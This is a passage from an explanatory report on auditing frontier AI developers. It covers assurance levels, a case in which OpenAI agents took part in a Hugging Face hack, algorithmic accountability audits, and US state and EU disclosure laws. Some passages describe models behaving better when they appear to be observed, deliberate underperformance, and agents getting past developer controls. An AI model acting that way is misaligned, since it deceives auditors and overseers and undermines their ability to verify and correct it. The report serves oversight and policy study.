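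At AAL-3 the auditor no longer depends on the company's list. With continuous access to computing records, an auditor could say that every model above an agreed size passed its tests before its first use, and that no hidden training run exceeded that size. Small models and lightly adjusted versions of large ones could still escape notice. The findings also depend on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues accept that someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

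The paper describes AAL-4 as "treaty-grade" because it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China. At this level, an auditor could confirm the example claim even assuming that a well-funded company had tried hard to evade detection, since the checks should reveal even fairly small hidden training runs. Some doubt would remain about entirely new methods of evasion and undiscovered flaws in well-studied cryptography.

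Even an AAL-4 finding would not guarantee that the safety tests were any good unless the audit also compared them with an outside standard. Buyers and regulators would therefore be sensible to ask which standard an auditor applied as well as which level the audit reached.

Brundage and colleagues want at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. As an illustration, the most advanced might include any company that within the past year had produced a system less than three months behind the best available at the time.

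### What level audits reach today

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated the best current practice as AAL-1. Most evaluators had only the access that ordinary customers have, and they rarely had more than a few weeks to work, sometimes only days. The non-profit evaluator METR conducted what Brundage and colleagues considered one of the first AAL-1 audits, a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The group knew of no outside assessment of any frontier company's safety culture and no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

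Companies also differed in their use of outside evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with them, while Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessments without naming the assessors. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still recommended that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit. It added that outsiders could not tell which body within the company could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

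Some investigations have since gone deeper on narrow questions. After OpenAI's agents took part in a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR investigated independently and published its report in August 2026. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes the evidence as about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of words or word fragments long, including the agents' raw reasoning. This is more than most evaluators see. But an AAL-2 audit must also cover the company's broader practices, so even a thorough investigation of one incident does not qualify.

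AAL-1 therefore still seems the best description of the general level. *AViD Workshop 2026*, the organisers' account of a May workshop attended by more than 100 researchers and engineers, likewise describes an ecosystem for independent auditing as only "beginning to emerge".

### What AAL-3 and AAL-4 still need

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-3 at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. The main obstacle is completeness, because an auditor would have to be confident that no employee had switched off a safety feature, which takes only moments, or carried a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. They suggest combining rewards for whistleblowers with technical methods such as proof of training, which is evidence that a particular training process produced a particular model.

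The records an auditor most needs may also reveal the company's secrets. Companies could vet auditors thoroughly and divide the sensitive material among them. They could also use zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a statement about private data is true that don't reveal the data. These proofs still take too much computing to be practical for the largest models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried the software PySyft with secure enclaves on Nvidia chips, so that the evaluator and the developer could each protect their own information. So far this has worked only on small models that were not in commercial use.

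Auditors at these levels also need a way to watch a company continuously. Regulators of large banks and American nuclear plants place inspectors on site, and AI auditors could also work on site. Another option is a data diode, a device that lets information leave a server but not enter it. Auditors might use one to confirm regularly that a data centre is still running an audited model and has not started training a new one.

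The paper calls for other teams to attack all these tools, because a monitoring system that a company can fool might be worse than none. It also calls for early pilots at the leading companies. Its estimates of 2027 for both levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon, so the dates are better read as what a serious effort might achieve than as a forecast.

### Why audit findings should expire

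Suppose an auditor confirms the example claim on 1 March, and the next day the company starts using a new model that nobody has tested. The report is still accurate about February, but it could easily mislead a customer who reads it in June.

Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If one of these changes materially, the finding should lose its status until an auditor has reviewed it. Similarly, an aviation organisation must seek to amend its certificate if changes mean that it no longer meets the requirements.

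How often auditors examine something should depend on how fast it changes. A company's management and safety culture might need a thorough review once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as a public model's behaviour and settings. For the example claim, an annual review could cover the rules for approving models, each new model would prompt a check of its test results, and an automated alert could report the first time anyone used that model.

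Financial auditors have thresholds for what counts as a material change, but there is no agreement yet on how much an AI model's abilities must change before an old finding lapses. Under a strict rule, auditors would never finish because developers adjust their systems all the time, while a loose rule would leave outdated findings in force.

Detecting the changes is also difficult. One early tool, stampr-AI, queries a model from outside to look for changes in its "fingerprint." Researchers have done little to establish whether such methods would also reveal new filters or new standing instructions to the model.

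### The industry's view

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes its member companies' practices in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) and says that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but do not replace it. Internal teams know their systems and how they built them, while outsiders bring independence and specialist knowledge.

The Forum says outsiders can confirm a company's own results, test a model by their own methods, or supply expertise that the company lacks. For instance, if a company reports that a model fell just short of a danger threshold, outsiders might repeat the tests. They sometimes find scoring errors, or find that small changes in the wording of a question alter the outcome. But exact repetition may be impossible, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

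Brundage and colleagues agree with the Forum that auditing should complement internal work, but they disagree about who decides what the outsider sees. In the Forum's account, developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment should go, and provide "only the minimum information necessary" while protecting training data and weights. An AAL-3 auditor would have both, along with authority to investigate any area of concern. The Forum's report does not reject this broader kind of auditing, because it does not cover it. But an assessor who sees only what the developer considers necessary has no good way to check whether the developer's list of models is complete.

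### Cost and the supply of auditors

Technology companies have objected to the cost of audits. NetChoice, a trade group, opposed the Illinois bill, arguing that each dollar spent on compliance is a dollar not spent on advancing AI or on safety research. This is true, but the sums look modest for the large developers that the Illinois audit requirement covers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. An AAL-1 audit at $600,000 would cost such a company less than 0.12% of its annual revenue, and an AAL-3 audit at, say, $5 million a year would cost less than 1%.

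The cost estimates may be too low, however. Brundage and colleagues describe them as highly uncertain, and Hall and Thompson report that METR spent about $400,000 on AI use alone to investigate the Hugging Face incident. A small start-up might also abandon a product because it could not afford even a basic audit. Brundage and colleagues accept this and would weigh it when deciding which companies to audit.

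A shortage of auditors may be harder to overcome than the cost of audits. NetChoice exaggerated when it complained that Illinois would require audits by "non-existent auditors with undefined standards", but Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. Among evaluators, METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Kahn notes that AI companies often hire away the few people with the right mix of skills.

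In September 2026, Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported a more demanding view from Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argued that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it can't audit a job that none of its members understand.

In the interview with Kahn, Brundage proposes assembling auditing "dream teams" from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, AI safety non-profits and universities. Brundage and colleagues also propose accrediting auditors and giving extra training to academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills needed. They point out that independent product-testing laboratories multiplied once there was enough demand.

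This is a plausible way to staff AAL-1 audits. The paper says that broad coverage at the lower levels is probably achievable, but accepts that auditors could not immediately meet demand for the highest levels from every developer. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, but the companies in the White House accord agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, and auditors who take on too much work too quickly may do it badly.

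### Leaks and divided loyalties

An auditor with deep access could leak a company's secrets, perhaps to a competitor that uses the same auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work on the company's premises or on laptops that the company issues and monitors. Different auditors could see different parts of the sensitive material, and contracts would make them liable for leaks. Companies already accept similar arrangements when they show confidential records to a possible buyer. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may.

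Working inside the company reduces the risk of leaks but creates a risk that auditors will grow too close to its staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo worried that auditors who went for drinks with the staff would find it hard to criticise people who were almost friends. Yet Chiodo also said that auditors need access to people above all, because receiving a million documents is no more useful to them than receiving none.

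An auditor probably cannot get the benefits of working closely with an AI company without some risk to its independence. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods before people move between AI companies and audit firms, and using several auditors at AAL-3 so that nobody has to rely on one team's independence.

Secrecy also limits what the public learns from an audit. Amodei wants Anthropic to be able to redact proprietary and security-sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo and Edwards doubt that a company can separate the two in practice. Brundage and colleagues propose that the board receive the full report and that the auditor state publicly whether the published summary is fair. METR did something similar for Anthropic when it read the unredacted text and commented on the redactions. This protects readers somewhat, as long as the auditor, not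 the company, has the final word on whether the summary is fair.

### Checklists and outdated methods

Audits can turn into paperwork, because people judged by a measure tend to work on the measure and neglect what it was supposed to represent (Goodhart's law). US inspectors have repeatedly criticised financial auditors for ticking boxes in ways that can miss larger problems.

Brundage and colleagues propose fixing the goals of an audit while leaving its methods flexible. Auditors would choose their own tests, keep the test questions secret and widen an investigation if they found something unexpected. Researchers could also give two auditors the same evidence to see whether they reached the same conclusion. AVERI's Sean McGregor has released BenchRisk, a system for rating the quality of AI tests. An auditor could use it to vouch for a company's internal tests without publishing them.

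Flexibility could let a company look for an auditor with lenient methods, which is partly why the authors want a separate body to oversee the auditors. Illinois will need some common rules in any case. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* notes that the state's law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and that auditors still have to strengthen their methods to meet them. It suggests that a state agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

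Standards typically take years to revise, while AI models change within months. A recent experiment by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, shows how this mismatch can affect an audit. Its researchers gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the differences were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously, and reasoned at greater length and more critically, when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones do not. An auditor might therefore see better behaviour than ordinary users do, with no obvious sign of the difference.

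Chiodo's remedy is to sample a model's behaviour when it does not appear to expect observation. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems, and admitted that the field does not really know how to solve this problem. At AAL-2 and above, auditors would use access to a model's internals to look for deliberate underperformance, which should help, though those methods are also at an early stage.

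Auditors increasingly need AI to do their work. METR used AI models to read the Hugging Face transcripts, and then had to question whether those models described the other agents' conduct accurately.

These difficulties matter less for the dates in the example claim, because an auditor can check dates against logs, approval records and interviews, much as auditors do in older industries.

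## Scrutiny on behalf of the people AI affects

A company-wide audit serves people who can act on its findings, such as directors, regulators and business customers. Researchers, lawyers and journalists who work on algorithmic accountability begin instead with cases of harm to individuals, and ask whether those people can discover the harm, contest it and obtain redress. For example, someone who loses part of her disability benefits because of a computer program may not know that a program was involved. If she finds out, she needs a way to challenge the decision and get the money back.

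*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in Idaho where an algorithm determined welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained a court injunction that stopped the cuts. A technical test of the algorithm, however good, could not have stopped them on its own.

Birhane and colleagues use the word "audit" for any independent assessment of a specific AI system that aims at accountability, even if the investigators have no confidential information. They call an auditor "internal" if it has a contract with the company it audits, so most of the private firms that would carry out company-wide audits would count as internal.

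### Auditing from inside the company

Outside investigators usually examine an AI system after its release, when it may already have harmed people. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed catching problems earlier by having a dedicated team of employees audit products before launch. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google.

The paper illustrates the process with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse. The audit has five stages:

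1. In scoping, the auditors ask what the product is for, whom it might harm and which of the company's ethical principles apply.
2. In mapping, they work out who built which part, interview the engineers and start listing the ways the product could fail. A false alarm from the screening tool could separate a family, while a missed case could leave a child in danger.
3. In artifact collection, they gather the documents that the developers should have written. These include a description of the training data and a "model card", which explains what the model is for and how well it works for different groups.
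4. In testing, they try to make the product fail. The smile detector turns out to work less well for some groups of people.
5. In reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on remedies with the engineers. The consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied photographs, and it might delay or cancel the screening tool.

An internal team can study training data and unfinished versions of a model, which outsiders seldom see, but it measures the product against principles the company wrote for itself. The paper acknowledges that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest" with the people they audit, and warns that audits could become a form of reputation management. It calls for marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, but its five stages give a family no way to appeal if the screening tool wrongly flags them.

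### Auditors without ties to the company

Raji, Xu and colleagues argued in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) that internal audits are valuable but that nobody should rely on them alone. Companies tend to listen to customers and regulators, and the people their products affect may be neither. A company that makes policing software will probably consult the police, but residents of the neighbourhoods they patrol may want something different. Companies can also ignore or suppress bad news from their own staff, as Facebook reportedly did when its researchers warned about bias and misinformation campaigns.

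Hiring an outside firm does not solve this if the company chooses the firm and decides what it may examine. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. The audit reviewed the documentation for just one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

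*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses "audit-washing", in which powerful interests use audits to appear accountable without being accountable. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, came close to this when it claimed to be 100% accurate across all demographic groups according to an ACLU method. Even if true, the claim did not address the lawsuits over how the company had obtained people's photographs.

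Evidence from other industries suggests that who chooses and pays auditors affects what they find. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the firms they audited did. Car owners who can choose their inspectors tend to choose lenient ones. Raji, Xu and colleagues therefore see significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or a central fund pay them.

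They also suggest a national system through which the public could report harm from algorithms. Auditors would concentrate on products that attract repeated complaints, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs and medical devices. Complaints are an imperfect guide, because people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report even a problem with their street, so the system would have to seek out their views. A register would hold at least a summary of every audit, making it harder for a company to hide a bad result.

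### Which investigations have had consequences

Even independent investigations may not lead to action. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, along with the work of journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultancies and government bodies. Only some of these investigations led to consequences. Many academic studies stopped at measurement. Among the academic studies of a particular product, model or algorithm, 32.5% of the abstracts mentioned some form of "bias", but only 14% mentioned "accountability".

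These are some of the cases in which something did change:

| Investigator | Subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | An algorithm for liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients | Official action ended its use |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group | Proctorio, a company that monitors students during exams | A student won a civil lawsuit |
| Foxglove, a non-profit law firm | The exam regulator's algorithm for setting A-level grades in England | The regulator reversed its use |
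| UK Information Commissioner's Office | TikTok's use of children's data | A fine of £12.7 million |
| Academics (the *Gender Shades* study) | Facial analysis software that made more errors on darker-skinned women | Companies improved their systems |
| ORCAA, a consultancy | HireVue's assessments of job candidates | HireVue dropped facial analysis, but only after a campaign group complained to a federal regulator |

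Birhane and colleagues judged journalism the most effective form of scrutiny. In their view, an investigation's success depends less on its technical method than on whether it names a specific target and makes specific demands. Good relations with the people affected also matter, and campaigners and journalists tend to have better ones than academics do.

The review cannot establish success rates, because it covered few organisations outside universities, including prominent ones such as ProPublica and The Markup, and because academic work may take years to have an effect. But it shows that investigators without confidential access have sometimes won changes that mattered to the people affected.

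### Legal protection for outside researchers

Outside investigators of AI systems take legal risks. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups. A company can also write terms of service that forbid the tests investigators need to run, and close the account of anyone who runs them.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI developers voluntarily make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest if the researchers followed established practices for disclosing security flaws, which usually involve telling the company before the public. A technical safe harbour would protect the same researchers from losing their accounts.

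In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide what counts as good faith. The proposal treats taking that decision away from companies as the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. A researcher about to publish findings that embarrass a company can't rely on a promise that lapses whenever the company doubts her motives. Bounties may not help her either, because they can come with non-disclosure agreements, as OpenAI's private bounty does.

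A safe harbour would let researchers test a public chatbot with less fear of a lawsuit, but it would not give them the developer's training data or internal records.

### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City has put some of these ideas into law. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The law covers software that employers use to screen people for jobs or promotion. Employers must hire an independent auditor each year, publish the audit results on their websites, and tell applicants that they use the software.

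The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it advances 60% of men and 42% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 42/60, or 0.7. By a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate further. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

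*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that much else is up to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools, and typically neither they nor their auditors can directly examine the vendor's training data.

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents to find out what the law had achieved for job seekers. They investigated 391 employers, randomly sampled from a list made up largely of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and gave the employers a chance to correct them.

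The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Even among the 267 employers with job openings in New York, only 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The researchers could not conclude that any of the other employers had broken the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions, so two companies could use the same software and only one might publish an audit. A company without a published audit might have no such tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty. Of the 26 employers that replied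 to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Without a list of the tools in use, nobody can tell how many audits are missing. Audits of AI developers have a similar completeness problem.

The published results may also give too favourable a picture. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors told interviewers in a related study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This could be rational, because a discrimination lawsuit that used the published figures could cost far more than the maximum fine, which *Null Compliance* puts at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Employers could also leave out groups that made up less than 2% of the data, and they omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous people.

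Local Law 144 does little to help a job seeker contest a decision. She cannot sue under it, and the employer has to offer her an alternative to the hiring tool only if another law requires one. None of the published reports explained enough to help her decide whether to apply. But the law may have changed some employers' behaviour, since one company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. More audits have also become public. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 reports covering 116 bias audits.

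The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

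The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* predicted that the department would enforce more aggressively across its work under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. This might expose more defective audits, but employers would still decide whether the law applied to them. *Null Compliance* proposes that such laws should cover any system that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it, and that employers should file their reports in one public place.

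### What affected people would ask about the example claim

A job seeker rejected by an AI model would seldom ask about the claim "We run no model inside the company until it has passed our safety tests." Even if the claim were true of the company behind the model, she would still not know why the model rejected her or how to appeal.

If a developer used an unreleased model to screen applicants for its own jobs in New York City, and the model's score counted for more than any other factor, Local Law 144 would require a bias audit whether or not the model had passed the company's safety tests. An applicant would want to know whether those tests covered discrimination and who decided what they covered. She would probably care much less whether the company ran them before or after it first used the model.

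Outside investigators could do little to verify the claim, and a complaints system depends on somebody noticing harm. Journalists might have more success if an employee talked to them.

### Catastrophic risks and confidential access

Researchers who worry about catastrophic risks can reply that outsiders without confidential access would miss the most serious dangers. Brundage and colleagues, arguing for company-wide audits, point out that developers may not release their most dangerous systems to the public. Complaints also tend to come from people who have already been harmed, which would be too late if a model helped somebody make a biological weapon.

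This is a strong argument against relying on tests of public products, but Raji, Xu and colleagues don't want outsiders to have to rely on such tests. They consider lack of access the most significant weakness of AI auditing, and note that every audit system they surveyed in other industries gives auditors some confidential information. Government inspectors of nursing homes see clinical records, for example, even though the homes neither choose nor pay them. In AI, NIST tests facial recognition through an interface that lets companies protect their models.

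Access does not guarantee that auditors will ask the right questions. NIST tested facial recognition systems for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It reported only after *Gender Shades* was published that the systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

The two sides could therefore agree that independent auditors should have confidential access but still disagree about who should qualify. Raji, Xu and colleagues would accredit public interest groups, law firms and journalists as well as academics. This seems reasonable for hiring tools, where a leak would mainly embarrass the company or help its competitors, but it is harder to defend when the confidential material could help somebody make a weapon. An interface like NIST's would also not be enough to check the example claim, because that requires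 the company's internal records. Raji, Xu and colleagues would not want the company to choose the auditor who sees those records.

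## Disclosure laws and public pledges

Journalists and academics can force an AI developer to disclose very little, but states can demand more. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Congress has passed nothing comparable, and the White House relies on promises that six companies made in September 2026.

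### The "trust but verify" position

The state laws draw on the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill, in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Scott Singer and colleagues wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the report's reasoning and advises California on putting it into practice.

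Legislators face what the Carnegie report calls an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in an ineffective requirement, but waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. For example, a law might require every developer to run a particular test of hacking ability. If newer models learned to recognise the test, developers would still have to run it, even though the results would mean little.

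Under "trust but verify", companies design their own risk management, because they have most of the technical expertise. They disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies collect the disclosures and check the companies' claims. Legislators can then use the findings to write stricter rules. In the hacking example, they could see which tests had given useful warnings and require those.

This approach makes sense while companies understand their models better than officials do. But it lets each company decide at first what counts as adequate, and it works only if someone does the verifying. Singer and colleagues call California's law a critical first step and say the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. They also consider several basic choices unsettled, including how detailed a company's disclosures should be and how officials should sort incident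 reports. One of the writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the California agency that receives those reports, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic.

### California's SB 53: who must publish what

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States.

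California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Most of the act's duties fall on large frontier developers.

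The count of operations includes later training. If a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to adjust it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies, although neither stage would have reached the threshold alone. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update these definitions. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a developer or model is covered. They can't easily do this now because developers don't have to publish their operation counts.

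The act deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The act therefore does not cover the biased hiring tools that New York City regulates.

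A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it handles ten matters, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the security of unreleased weights, and its use of outside assessors. The act doesn't set the thresholds or choose the tests. A company could presumably meet the requirement on outside assessors by describing a very small role for them.

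But the company must then follow its framework, which turns a voluntary safety policy into one the state can enforce. The company may weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, stating basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Companies may redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

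### What California learns in confidence

The transparency report is due when a company "deploys" a model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party. Use by the company's own programmers therefore does not trigger the report. A separate rule requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

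This duty is important because few other rules cover models that haven't been released to customers, but it is limited. The office receives summaries, not test results or logs. The public can't obtain the summaries because the act exempts them from California's public records law. The duty also leaves the completeness problem unsolved, because when a company sends nothing, officials can't tell whether it assessed a model and didn't report it, never assessed the model, or has no such model.

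Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can report incidents too. The definition of an incident is narrow:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
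- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

An attack by AI agents that injured nobody and did $20 million of damage would count only under the last item. The Hugging Face hack might therefore have fallen outside the duty to report, depending on how OpenAI's agents got past the company's controls. Singer and colleagues write that California still has to ensure, among other things, that it gets enough information on serious incidents.

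From January 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. This resembles the incident sharing proposed in 2020. The drawback is that customers will not learn which company had an incident.

### Whistleblowers and penalties in California

Employees may know about a broken promise long before officials do. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored concerns its staff raised about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face hack.

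The California legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, says SB 53 creates "enhanced whistleblower protections". A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed of their response.

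"Covered" employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but a programmer who only uses an untested model to write code probably does not. The programmer would have to rely on California's general protection for workers who report lawbreaking. That protection helps if the company has broken its published framework, which breaches the act, but it helps less if the company has only broken a promise made in an interview.

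The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Large developers are also forbidden to make such statements about whether they follow their framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for making a false statement, omitting a required document, failing to report an incident or failing to follow its framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

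A company can breach only the promises its framework makes, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording. Publication partly counters this, because customers and journalists can compare different companies' frameworks.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles California's SB 53 more than its sponsors first intended. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The legislature amended it in March 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

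The remaining differences mostly make New York stricter. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 72 hours begin once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it can't delay reporting by leaving an inquiry unfinished. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and quarterly summaries on internal use. The office may also write further reporting rules without new legislation. This power might matter more than the shorter deadline, because the office could require more detail if the summaries turned out to have too little.

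Neither state requires a frontier developer to hire an outside assessor, but Illinois will from January 2028. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* notes that the Illinois act also has rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. Illinois will require audits before it has settled how to do them. California instead began with the auditors, enacting one law in 2026 that asks a state agency to develop standards for AI auditors and another that sets up a register and bars unregistered auditors from offering AI audits. If these laws work, California will have a supply of recognised auditors before it requires frontier developers to use them.

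The European Union's AI Act is binding, and the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers companies a way to show that they comply with the act. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each one. Qualified independent evaluators must also test each model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, though the act still applies to it.

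| Law or code | Outside assessment | Time allowed for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No requirement, but companies must describe their use of it | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
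| Illinois act, from January 2027 | Annual independent audit, from January 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Independent evaluators, with the two exceptions above | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the AI Act, a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $900 million for a company with $30 billion in revenue, which is 300 times the highest fine for a single violation in New York or Illinois. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose such fines on developers of general-purpose models.

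Private citizens cannot sue under New York's act. Duball describes a class action in California against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, in which the plaintiffs rely on a computer fraud statute and cite SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If the suit succeeds, the threat of damages could influence developers more than the fines do.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business, xAI, signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump posted it on his social network, Truth Social. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) follows the text closely. Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

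1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
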